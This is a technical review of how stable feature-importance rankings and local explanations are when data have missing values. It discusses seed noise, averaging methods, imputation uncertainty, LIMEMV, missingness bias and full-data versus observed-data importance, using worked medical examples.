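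They call the 68% figure conservative because 20 models will miss many unstable pairs. A pair that flips 10% of the time, for example, has only a 32% chance of being detected. But the survey can also count stable pairs as unstable. A pair that flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable, and with 20 such pairs, at least one would look unstable about 79% of the time if the pairs were independent. The survey is therefore good evidence that most tables contain some pair whose order depends on the seed, but much weaker evidence that most rankings are unreliable as a whole.

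The simulation with missing data used 20 pairs of highly correlated features and 30 models per condition. It also covered gaps that depend on the data.

| Mechanism | Share missing | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No missing values | 0% | 12 of 20 |
| MCAR | 10% | 20 of 20 |
| MCAR | 20% | 20 of 20 |
| MAR | 5% | 17 of 20 |
| MAR | 20% | 20 of 20 |
| MNAR | 5% | 18 of 20 |
| MNAR | 20% | 20 of 20 |

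At 10% random deletion, at most eight of the 20 unstable pairs are due to the missing values.

The count also gives little information about how unstable each feature pair is. The flip rate in this experiment appears to be the share of all pairs of models that disagree. If two of the 30 models disagree with the other 28, that share is already 13%, above the 10% threshold used elsewhere in the paper. At least one feature pair reached the highest possible value after 10% random deletion, which means the models split evenly. An average flip rate would show whether the other feature pairs were close to that value or barely over the threshold.

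### Averaging over models

To reduce retraining noise, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method that trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance. With $M$ models, the noise in the gap between two features' importances falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeatedly resampling the explanation of one model did not help, because all the resamples reflect that model's reliance on some features over others.

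A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that a version of DASH with deliberately varied models raised stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on breast cancer data. On the California housing data, where rankings were already stable, stability rose only from 0.97 to 0.98.

The price is completeness. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so an honest average reports a tie. With a finite number of models the averages never match exactly, and a test has to decide what counts as a tie:

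$$Z = \frac{|\text{average gap}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap over the $M$ models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the analyst reports the two features as tied.

A higher $Z$ means the order of the averages is probably right, but it doesn't make a single model's ranking reliable. Caraker and colleagues treat pairs with a high $Z$ as stable, which conflicts with their own flip-rate formula. With 25 models, $Z = 1.96$ corresponds to $\Delta/\sigma = 0.39$, and about one model in three would still reverse the order. An average describes what the training procedure tends to learn, and the one model a hospital uses may differ from it.

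The number of models needed depends on how close the features are in importance. For a 95% chance of the right order, it is about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. The largest perimeter and largest area in the breast cancer data have a $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. The paper reports that this pair flips 45% of the time with one model, 30% with averages of 25, and never with averages of 50. The last figure is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models and so only one possible average of 50. The formula gives a flip rate of about 14% for averages of that size.

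In a deletion test, averaging over seeds at every level of deletion keeps retraining noise from looking like an effect of missing data. If two features are tied at baseline, a swap between them should not count as a change in the ranking.

### Confidence intervals after imputation

Imputation adds its own uncertainty. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright use simulations to examine how well confidence intervals account for it. They study importance scores and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

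Two of their methods, mean filling and MissForest, are single imputation methods, which each produce one filled table. For multiple imputation, they used two versions of MICE, one with random forests and one with predictive mean matching, which fills a gap with an observed value from a record with a similar prediction. MICE produced 10, 20 and 40 filled tables when 10%, 20% and 40% of the values were missing, respectively.

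The standard way to combine the results from $m$ filled tables is Rubin's rules. If $W$ is the average variance of the importance score within a table and $B$ is the variance between tables, the total variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Suppose $W$ is 0.0004 and $B$ is 0.0003. With 20 filled tables, $T$ is 0.000715, which gives a standard error of 0.027. An analyst with only one filled table cannot estimate $B$ and would report a standard error of 0.020 from $W$ alone. The formula with $m = 1$ gives a true standard error of 0.032, so the analyst's nominal 95% interval would contain the correct value only about 78% of the time.

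The study found that in most cases, only multiple imputation came close to 95%. The table shows the results for XGBoost with 40% of the data missing at random.

| Method | Linear outcome | Non-linear outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | Very poor for importance scores, poor for partial dependence | Somewhat better, still poor |
| MissForest | Poor | Somewhat better, still poor |
| MICE, predictive mean matching | Tended to exceed complete data | Good for partial dependence, worse for importance scores |
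| MICE, random forests | Tended to exceed complete data | Exceeded complete data, except for permutation importance |

Single imputation fails partly because it biases the scores and partly because it makes their intervals too narrow. Mean filling narrowed the intervals in the wine data and in some of the simulations. A deletion test that uses mean filling can therefore show a low noise floor even when the scores are wrong.

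Each interval also describes importance at only one missingness level, so finding out whether importance changed requires an interval for the difference between two levels.

### Splitting the variance

In an invented example, an analyst trains a model six times on the original table with different seeds. One feature's importance scores, in hundredths, are 27, 33, 30, 31, 29 and 30, with an average of 30 and a variance of 4. At each missingness level, the analyst then makes three separate random deletions, or *masks*, and trains the model with two seeds on each.

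| Share deleted | First mask | Second mask | Third mask | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31, 27 | 26, 28 | 32, 30 | 29 |
| 20% | 24, 28 | 29, 31 | 27, 29 | 28 |
| 30% | 22, 26 | 27, 25 | 29, 27 | 26 |

An analyst with only one run per level could compare a baseline score of 33 with a score of 22 at 30% deletion and report that importance had fallen by a third. Another could compare 27 with 27 and report no change. On average, the score fell by 13%.

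The variance over the three deletion levels splits as follows:

1. **Seed.** Within a mask, only the seed differs. The variance of two scores is half their squared difference, which is 8 for the first mask at each level and 2 for the others. The average is 4.
2. **Mask.** At 10% deletion, the masks average 29, 27 and 31, which have a variance of 4. The other levels also give 4. Each mask's average still contains half of the seed variance, so subtracting 2 leaves 2.
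3. **Level.** The level averages of 29, 28 and 26 have a variance of 2.33. Each is the average of three masks, so $4/3 = 1.33$ of this is noise, which leaves 1.

Seeds account for 57% of the total of 7, masks for 29% and the missingness level for 14%. These are rough estimates from few runs, but they show that little of the movement in the rankings comes from having more missing data.

The noise floor is the average difference between two baseline runs, which is 2.4 for the same scores. The table compares it with the average difference between a baseline run and a run after deletion, and also gives an interval for the drop in the average score.

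| Share deleted | Average change | Ratio to the floor | Drop in average score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1 (−2.1 to 4.1) |
| 20% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2 (−1.1 to 5.1) |
| 30% | 4.1 | 1.7 | 4 (0.9 to 7.1) |

Only the result at 30% is clearly more than noise. An absolute change can't be negative, so it averages 2.4 from retraining noise alone. For the same reason, the mean relative importance change used in the CACTUS studies would be about 8% for this feature with no deletion.

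### A fair comparison

A comparison of several models that keeps these sources apart, and avoids the unequal conditions of the CACTUS studies, could proceed like this:

1. **Fix the plan.** Choose the stability measures, the length of the top list, the missingness levels and the procedure for tuning each model before deleting any values.
2. **Set aside test records without added gaps.** Fit the imputation and tune the models on the training records only. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, warns that using the whole dataset for these steps makes a model's performance look better than it is.
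3. **Use the same masks for every model.** Draw at least 20 at each level, so that no model loses because of one unlucky deletion. Include some masks in which the gaps depend on the data.
4. **Train with several seeds.** Do this at every level, including zero, and resample the training records as well to obtain a floor for deterministic models.
5. **Compute one common importance score for all models, along with each model's own.** Permutation importance is one option, but it can be noisy. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 396 unstable pairs out of 435 with permutation importance and 180 with Shapley values.
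6. **Use one common treatment of gaps, such as MICE, along with each model's own.**
7. **Report the change, the noise floor and the ratio between them.** The ratio alone can flatter a noisy model.
8. **Compare the models within each dataset, then calculate an interval across datasets.**

The dementia study *ITU-DESC* is a small example of the sixth step, because it based its interpretation mainly on the features that ranked high under both ways of handling the missing data.

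For a fixed number of training runs, using more masks lowers the variance of the average at each level more than using more seeds per mask. In the example above, that variance is 1.33 with three masks and two seeds each, and would fall to 1 with six masks and one seed each. However, separating the variance due to masks from the variance due to seeds requires at least two seeds on some masks. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reached a similar conclusion about comparing the accuracy of models. Varying more sources of chance at once brought their estimates closer to those of the ideal procedure, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

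The last step matters because some datasets are harder than others for every model. Suppose two models have these ratios of change to noise floor:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Treating the columns as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −0.6 to 1.4 for the difference, which suggests the models could be equally stable. The paired interval, which uses only the last column, is 0.28 to 0.52, so model A's ratio is clearly lower.

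The sample size here is five datasets, regardless of how many masks and seeds went into each ratio. A hundred runs on the bladder cancer data make the result for those patients more precise, but they still count as one dataset. Six models also give 15 pairs to compare, so the analyst should correct for multiple tests, as Patel did.

With three deletion levels, 20 masks, five seeds and 50 baseline runs, each model must be trained 350 times per treatment. Six models and two treatments bring the total to 4,200 trainings for each dataset, and multiple imputation adds more. This is practical for a table of 568 patients, where a tree model usually trains in seconds, but could take a long time for the 100,000 records of the Higgs data.

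## Explaining single predictions from incomplete records

A hospital with a trained model often has to explain its prediction for one patient whose record has gaps. The deletion test doesn't isolate this problem, because it changes the model as well as the record. Let $f_0$ be the model trained on the original table, $f_d$ the model retrained after deletion, $x$ a complete record and $x_d$ the same record with gaps. The change in the record's attributions $\phi$ then splits into two parts:

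$$\phi(f_d, x_d) - \phi(f_0, x) = \underbrace{\phi(f_0, x_d) - \phi(f_0, x)}_{\text{gaps in the record}} + \underbrace{\phi(f_d, x_d) - \phi(f_0, x_d)}_{\text{retraining}}$$

Keeping the model fixed removes the variation caused by retraining, including noise from random seeds. The remaining variation comes from how missing values are handled and from the explanation method.

Some of that remaining change is legitimate. For patient C in the four-patient example, replacing a lost protein value with the average removes both protein's contribution of 0.24 and the patient's excess risk. The explanation changes substantially, but it correctly describes the new prediction. A fair test of explanation methods therefore uses the same model and the same incomplete records for all of them, so that the prediction changes equally for each.

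*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) kept the models fixed in this way. The study used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. It hid the results of every combination of four costly tests (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype), then restored them to see what each hidden test would have changed.

### LIME for records with gaps

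LIME explains a prediction by creating thousands of altered copies of the record, getting the model's prediction for each, and fitting a linear model that gives more weight to the closest copies. It can't vary a missing value, and its linear model can't accept gaps. Filling the gaps first avoids both problems but can bias attributions even when the model stays the same. If the model accepts gaps, as XGBoost does, LIME also explains the filled-in record instead of the incomplete one the model received.

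Cinquini, Giannotti and colleagues, in *Handling Missing Values in Local Post-hoc Explainability*, propose an extension called LIMEMV, which works like this:

1. Compute each column's mean and standard deviation from the observed values, and the share of values missing.
2. Create 5,000 neighbours of the record. Vary the observed values as LIME does and leave the missing features blank, then fill some of the blanks so that each feature's share of gaps resembles its share in the dataset. The filling method is either MICE or kNN, which uses the most similar records.
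3. Ask the model for predictions and weight the neighbours by distance. The distance skips missing features and scales up the rest to compensate.
4. Fit a regression tree that accepts gaps to these predictions.
5. Score the features on the record's path through the tree. A score's size is the feature's normalised impurity reduction, and its sign depends on whether the average prediction rises or falls at the split.

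A missing feature can therefore get a score, because it is blank in some neighbours and filled in others. (As printed, the formula gives a minus sign to a split that raises the average, which contradicts the paper's own definition of a negative score and is probably a slip.)

To test the method, Cinquini and colleagues took seven complete datasets and deleted 4% to 32% of the values in some of the most important features. They compared each record's explanation before and after the deletion, with scores scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. The table shows the results when kNN filled in the missing values, either before LIME or inside LIMEMV.

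| Dataset | Kendall's tau, LIME | Kendall's tau, LIMEMV | Change in features with gaps, LIME | Change in features with gaps, LIMEMV | Change in other features, LIME | Change in other features, LIMEMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.211 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Diabetes | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.266 | 0.364 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
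| FICO | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0.223 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| German credit | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Iris | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.232 | 0.337 | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Titanic | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.542 | 0.521 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

LIMEMV kept the scores of features without missing values steadier on all seven datasets. It kept the order of the features steadier on four datasets and less steady on three. For features with missing values, it did better on three datasets and worse on four.

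LIMEMV's advantage over ordinary LIME may have little to do with missing values. Its tree gives zero to every feature off the record's path, and a score that is zero both times hasn't changed, whereas LIME's linear model gives many more features a non-zero score. Fitting a tree after ordinary imputation would settle this, but Cinquini and colleagues leave that for future work. The result also depends heavily on the filling method, since with MICE, LIMEMV had a lower tau than ordinary LIME on every dataset.

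Cinquini and colleagues also retrained XGBoost on the tables with missing values, so the experiment doesn't purely test a fixed model. They say that preliminary runs with gaps only in the explained records gave similar results overall. LIME generates neighbours at random, so two explanations of the same intact record also differ, and they don't report how large this difference is.

### Inputs the model has never seen

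Even when a record is complete, SHAP and LIME remove feature values to measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Most models need a value in every column, so these methods replace the removed values with substitutes such as the mean. This can produce combinations that never occur in real data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of the Lorenz system, a simple set of equations for convection, where replacing variables independently typically produces states that the system would not reach.

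*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. An explanation based on such predictions counts the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour. This systematic distortion is called **missingness bias**.

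A simple bias can change how an explanation ranks features. Suppose every removed feature lowers the predicted risk by 0.10 only because the input is unlike the training data. Putting a feature back then adds 0.10 to its real effect, so every Shapley value is 0.10 too high. Patient B's scores for age, smoking and protein change from −0.10, +0.20 and −0.08 to 0.00, +0.30 and +0.02, and age falls from second place to last by absolute value.

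Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after features are removed at random, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

A model that predicts cancer for 35% of intact records and 20% of reduced ones has a bias of 0.054. A bias of zero is not always the right target. If 35% of patients have cancer and the model has no data on any of them, the best prediction is "no cancer" for everyone, which gives a bias of 0.43. The measure also does not detect errors that cancel out between classes.

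MCal, the remedy proposed by Sridhar and colleagues, corrects the model's output without changing the model. It replaces the vector of raw class scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an input with features removed matches the model's original prediction for the full input. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary training finds the best correction of this form. The bias from removing features depends on the share removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share.

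MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on reduced inputs did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. Using a single correction for all shares of removed inputs usually did worse than retraining. On two of the three tabular datasets, letting XGBoost handle the removed values itself increased the bias, which is consistent with the distorted Shapley values for XGBoost in the experiments by Vo and colleagues.

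The explanations of the brain scans were scored on two metrics. **Sufficiency** is the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the top $k$ features, and **sensitivity** is the drop when it sees everything except those features. Both fell after calibration, for LIME and for SHAP. This is weak evidence of better rankings, because MCal trains the output to match the prediction on the complete input, whichever features are missing. Both drops could therefore shrink even for a random ranking. Low sensitivity can also mean that the ranking missed the features that matter.

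Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) give better evidence for a similar correction, ReCalX, in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. ReCalX adjusts the model's confidence according to the share of features removed. On credit data, it cut a neural network's average calibration error from 0.213 to 0.036, while ordinary calibration on intact records raised the error to 0.264. Decker and colleagues then retrained the model without the top-ranked features. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three raised the loss by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original one, so the top features in the corrected ranking were more useful.

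### How far an explanation can move

A mathematical limit on the change would be useful when no complete record is available for comparison. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive one for models whose predictions can't change too steeply. Suppose that moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the prediction by at most $L$. For Shapley values with $p$ features, where the stand-ins are fixed values or random draws from each column's data, they prove that

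$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \le 2\sqrt{p}\,L\,\|x - x'\|, \qquad \|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\| \le 2\sqrt{p}\,\max|f - f'|$$

The left formula limits the effect of changing the record from $x$ to $x'$, and the right one limits the effect of changing the model from $f$ to $f'$. The maximum is over all possible inputs.

In the linear model with three features, $L$ is 0.083. The table shows what the limit allows for patient C.

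| Change to the record | Distance | Limit | Actual change in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein off by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Protein missing, filled with the mean of 2 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Age missing, filled with zero | 70 | 20 | 1.40 |

The limit is loose, and Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. But it shows why deleting a value can change a record more than slightly. Deletion moves the record by the distance between the true value and the one filled in. That distance is largest for unusual patients, whose explanations depend most on that feature.

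The limit doesn't cover tree models, because their predictions jump at every split, so no finite $L$ exists. If XGBoost receives the missing value itself rather than an imputed one, the distance between a protein level of 5 and a blank is also undefined.

The limit for changed models helps explain why retraining is so disruptive. Two models can make the same predictions for every real patient but different predictions for the artificial inputs that the explanation method creates, so their explanations can differ. Drawing replacement values that are realistic given the rest of the record avoids this, but it can make explanations more sensitive to changes in the record when the features are strongly related.

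### Stability patient by patient

The relative importance change needs an adjustment for single records, because local scores have signs. A score that moves from +0.10 to −0.10 has an average of zero, which makes the ratio undefined, and taking absolute values first would hide the reversal. The pooled Bray–Curtis ratio avoids both problems if the differences use the signed scores:

$$c(x) = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i(x_d) - \phi_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(|\phi_i(x_d)| + |\phi_i(x)|\big)}$$

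This gives one number per record, from 0 to 2, and the analyst can compute the mean and spread across records. Rank correlation and top-k overlap work as before, with features ranked by the absolute value of their local scores.

Suppose the hospital loses the protein value of one patient at a time and fills in the mean.

| Patient | Relative change | Kendall's tau | Top feature before | Top feature after |
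|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1 | Age | Age |
| B | 0.24 | 1 | Smoking | Smoking |
| C | 0.75 | −1 | Protein | Age and smoking, tied |
| D | 0.18 | 1 | Age | Age |

The mean change is 0.33 with a spread of 0.25, and the average tau of 0.5 matches none of the four patients. The global ranking wouldn't change in any of these cases because protein was already last. A hospital that checked only the global ranking would miss that patient C's explanation had lost its main reason. The share of records whose top feature changes (here one in four) is therefore worth reporting along with the averages.

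Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, developed a rank-based measure of how robust the explanation for a single record is, which could be used here. They make about 100 slightly altered copies of the record, explain the same neural network's prediction for each, and average Spearman's rho between the original explanation and those of the copies. By default, an average of at least 0.80 counts as robust. If the record passes but the scores of similar records suggest that it shouldn't, they label it uncertain.

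For missing data, the analyst would replace the small alterations with random deletions. Vascotto and colleagues discard copies that change the predicted class. In a deletion test, this would remove the cases where a missing value matters most, so the analyst should report how many copies were discarded. Vascotto and colleagues also state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but rho can be negative, as in a reversal like patient C's.

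To measure the noise floor for a fixed model, it is enough to explain the intact record several times.

### Scoring a feature that is missing

Explanation software often gives a missing test a nonzero score because it treats the filled-in value as if it were real. Zero seems the natural score, since a missing value gave the model no information about the patient. Kamalov calls this problem "phantom attribution" and measures it as the share of total absolute attribution that goes to missing tests. The result depends on the method for handling missing values and on the reference that the Shapley values use for comparison.

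| Treatment of missing tests | Phantom share, average values as reference | Phantom share, sample of patients as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Mean filling plus a flag for missing tests | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Test left out of the input | 19.0% | 13.1% |

With a sample of patients as the reference, the share rose from 5–10% with one test missing to 28–45% with all four missing. Kamalov calls the 0% for mean filling an artefact, because the filled value and the reference value are identical. Multiple imputation probably scores highest because the values it fills in contain real information from the patient's other tests, which is then attributed to the missing test.

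However, the artefact suggests computing Shapley values over the observed features only and leaving the gap unfilled throughout. The missing feature then gets zero under any treatment, and the other scores still add up to the difference between the prediction and its baseline. This matches the "missingness" property that Lundberg and Lee require. A zero score would be wrong only if the fact that the test is missing carries information, and that fact should then get its own score.

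A zero also doesn't mean the test is unimportant. When Kamalov restored a hidden PET scan, the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the treatment, compared with 3% to 10% for genotype. For a real patient the true value is unknown, but the analyst can draw plausible values by multiple imputation, run the fixed model on each, and report the range of predictions next to the zero.

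Stability measures are best reported separately for features with gaps and features without them, as Cinquini and colleagues do. In the four-patient example, all of the change comes from protein, and the scores for age and smoking stay the same.

The explanation should also label the missing feature clearly. Kamalov had language models turn the attributions into short reports for doctors. Reports from three open-weight models acknowledged 88% of the gaps when the prompt named the missing tests, but only 48% when it didn't.

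## When a stable ranking is the right answer

Suppose a method ignores the data and always ranks the features alphabetically, with fixed scores. At every missingness level, its relative importance change is zero, its rank correlation with the baseline is 1 and its top-k overlap is 100%. No method could score better in a deletion test, but a doctor would learn nothing from this ranking.

*The Attribution Impossibility* discusses a similar case, in which every feature always gets the same share of the importance. Such a method is consistent with the theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because it gives up faithfulness. For two interchangeable features, any fixed order matches only half of the trained models, which is no better than chance.

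A real method can come close to this by accident. For example, ranking columns by variance would be very stable under random deletion. But the ranking would have no connection to the disease, and recording protein in different units could move protein from last place to first.

Stability therefore needs a measure of correctness beside it. For single predictions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one called **infidelity**. It changes the record $x$ by random amounts $I$ and compares the change in the prediction with the change that the attribution $\phi$ implies:

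$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

In the linear model with age, smoking and protein, moving patient C's values one at a time to the average changes the risk score by 0.10, −0.10 and 0.24. An attribution equal to the model's weights predicts all three changes exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If every feature must have the same weight, the best attribution is 0.017 per unit, with an infidelity of 0.014. That means a typical error of 0.12, about as large as the changes.

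Correctness and stability don't always conflict. Averaging an attribution over slightly altered copies of a record makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen its infidelity. But the choice of measure matters here too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and shows that any two of them can rank the same explanations differently.

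### Full data and observed data

Whether a ranking should stay the same depends on what it is meant to describe. *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data* (von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities, using the example of troponin, a blood marker for heart attacks.

- **Full-data importance**: A researcher wants to know how closely troponin is related to heart attacks, as if every patient had taken the test.
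- **Observed-data importance**: An engineer wants to know how much troponin helps a model in a hospital that will keep testing only some of its patients.

They define both through leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the rise in a model's expected loss when it has to do without feature $j$. Let $X^{*}$ be the true values, $X$ the recorded values with gaps, and $R$ a list of which values are present. With $Y$ as the outcome, $L$ as the loss and $f_{-j}$ as the model without feature $j$,

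$$\mathrm{LOCO}^{\mathrm{full}}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X^{*}_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X^{*}))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{LOCO}^{\mathrm{obs}}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}, R_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X, R))\big]$$

An analyst can calculate the second quantity directly from an incomplete table. The first involves values that nobody recorded, so it requires three assumptions:

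1. A recorded value is the true value, and one patient's gaps don't depend on another patient's data.
2. The analyst knows enough about how the gaps arise. MCAR is the easiest case and MNAR the hardest.
3. Every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record. Statisticians call this **positivity**.

Positivity often fails in hospitals, because no doctor orders every test for a patient who seems healthy.

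The two quantities also require different models, one trained for complete records and one for records with gaps. When von Kleist and colleagues trained a model on incomplete data and scored it on complete records, the result understated full-data importance.

Their analysis also gives a way to sort the usual treatments of missing values by what they estimate:

| Treatment | What the scores estimate |
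|---|---|
| Complete rows only | Full-data importance, if gaps are MCAR and enough rows are complete |
| Complete rows, each weighted by one over its chance of being complete | Full-data importance, if the analyst can estimate that chance |
| Multiple imputation using the outcome | Full-data importance, if the imputation model is right |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | Neither, because it assumes that the missing values add no information about the outcome |
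| A model that accepts gaps, or mean filling plus a flag for each gap | Observed-data importance |
| One best guess per gap, based on other columns | Neither |

The last row includes popular imputation methods such as kNN. Using the outcome to fill in a feature's missing values can overstate that feature's importance, as happened with MissForest. Methods that don't use the outcome fill in values that repeat information from other features, and that information then counts towards the importance of the wrong feature.

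In the bladder cancer comparison, LightGBM accepts missing values, so its scores describe the data with its gaps. The published formula for CACTUS compares the classes using only recorded values, so it estimates a full-data quantity when values are missing completely at random (MCAR). Some of the movement in LightGBM's ranking could therefore be a correct response to the missing values.

### A strong test that few patients get

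Suppose a model predicts the extent of heart damage from three independent features, and the relation is linear. On complete data, leaving out troponin raises the expected squared error by 9, leaving out the ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) raises it by 4, and leaving out age raises it by 1. Every patient has an ECG and a recorded age, but only a random share $m$ of patients take the troponin test. For the others, the model's best guess is the average troponin level, which doesn't reduce the error, so troponin's observed-data importance is $9m$.

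| Share tested | Troponin, full data | Troponin, observed data | Troponin's place, observed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9.0 | First |
| 50% | 9 | 4.5 | First |
| 30% | 9 | 2.7 | Second |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | Third |

When only 10% of patients have a troponin value, the correct observed-data ranking has a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with the baseline, which a deletion test would count as very unstable. Yet an engineer who kept troponin in first place would be wrong about the model's main source of information, because most patients have no troponin value. The researcher, however, should still get a score close to 9 from the same incomplete table.

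Strong but rarely used tests are common in practice. *Deciding What to Measure* (von Kleist, 2025) cites a review of 63 studies in which doctors underused 17 of 47 diagnostic tests in more than half of cases.

To find which test a hospital should perform more often, von Kleist and colleagues propose the **feature measurement importance gradient**, because neither kind of importance measures this. They multiply the odds of measuring a feature by a factor $\delta$ and calculate how fast the expected loss falls as $\delta$ rises from 1. The method doesn't need positivity, because odds of zero stay zero when multiplied, so no patient gets a test that they had no chance of getting before.

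In the troponin example, the gradient is $9m(1-m)$, which is 0 when everyone takes the test, 2.25 at 50% and 0.81 at 10%. The value is lower at 10% than at 50% because the same change in odds adds fewer tests, not because an additional test is worth less. A hospital that pays per test should divide the gradient by $m(1-m)$, which gives 9 whenever some patients still go untested.

### Four experiments

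Von Kleist and colleagues tested these ideas on 100,000 simulated records, each with three features at three points in time.

| Experiment | Strength of the features | Share measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 2 : 3 | 75%, 50%, 30%, at random | Full-data importance rises from the first feature to the third; observed-data importance is flat |
| 2 | 1 : 2 : 3 | About the same, but gaps depend on a feature's value | Observed-data importance of the third feature falls further |
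| 3 | 1 : 2 : 3 | 40%, 20%, 10%, at random | Using complete rows gives strongly biased estimates |
| 4 | Equal, but the third never changes over time | 100%, 50%, and 100% at first, then 50% | The gradient is zero for the first feature, positive for the second and slightly negative for the third |

In the second experiment, a gap in one feature reveals something about another feature's value, so the model has less need of the value itself. (The text describes the third feature as the cause of the gaps, but the published settings give the second.)

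The bias in the third experiment comes from a shortage of complete records. The chance that a record has all nine values is about one in 700 in the first experiment and one in two million in the third. Positivity still holds in theory because the chance isn't zero, but that doesn't help an analyst with only 100,000 records.

An ideal model would ignore a repeated measurement and the gradient would be zero, so the slightly negative gradient in the fourth experiment probably reflects an imperfect model. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the model wasn't retrained for each bootstrap sample. All four experiments use synthetic data, so it is still unknown how much the two kinds of importance differ in real hospitals.

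*Random Forest variable importance with missing data* (Hapfelmeier, Ulm and Hothorn, 2012), an older simulation study, supports the distinction. They simulated tables of 100 records with six features, deleted up to 30% of the values in three of the features, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They tested a new importance score, computed by sending records down random branches wherever a tree splits on the feature being scored, so it works even when that feature's value is missing.

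Under this score, features with gaps lost importance, and a complete feature correlated with one of them gained some. Hapfelmeier and colleagues consider both changes correct, because the forest relies more on the complete feature. Multiple imputation recovered the importance the features had in complete data, except when the highest values were missing. Both methods worked as intended, but only multiple imputation would score well on a deletion test.

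### Random gaps and gaps with a cause

Under MCAR, deleting values does not change the relation between a feature and the outcome, so an estimate of full-data importance should stay the same apart from noise. Capała and colleagues have this situation in mind when they ask for stable importance, since they refer to missing values without any pattern. An observed-data ranking can still rightly change if the features are correlated or some columns lose more values than others.

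When data are missing at random (MAR), a stable ranking can be wrong from the start. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients with cancer and 1,000 without, and half of each group is over 60. Doctors order a protein test for everyone over 60 but for only one in ten younger patients. Among patients over 60, the protein is high in 80% of those with cancer and 20% of those without. Among younger patients, it is high in half of those with cancer and half of those without, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A second marker, available for everyone, separates patients with cancer from those without by 0.45.

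| Calculation | Protein | Rival marker | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, if everyone took the test | 0.30 | 0.45 | Rival |
| Patients who took the test | 0.55 | 0.45 | Protein |
| Tested patients, with each younger one counted ten times | 0.30 | 0.45 | Rival |

A deletion test that starts from the hospital's table removes values at random, so protein stays at about 0.55 and ranks first at every level of deletion. This ranking is stable but wrong for the study population as a whole. Weighting corrects it, but only because some younger patients took the test. If none had, the positivity assumption would fail and weighting could not correct the estimate.

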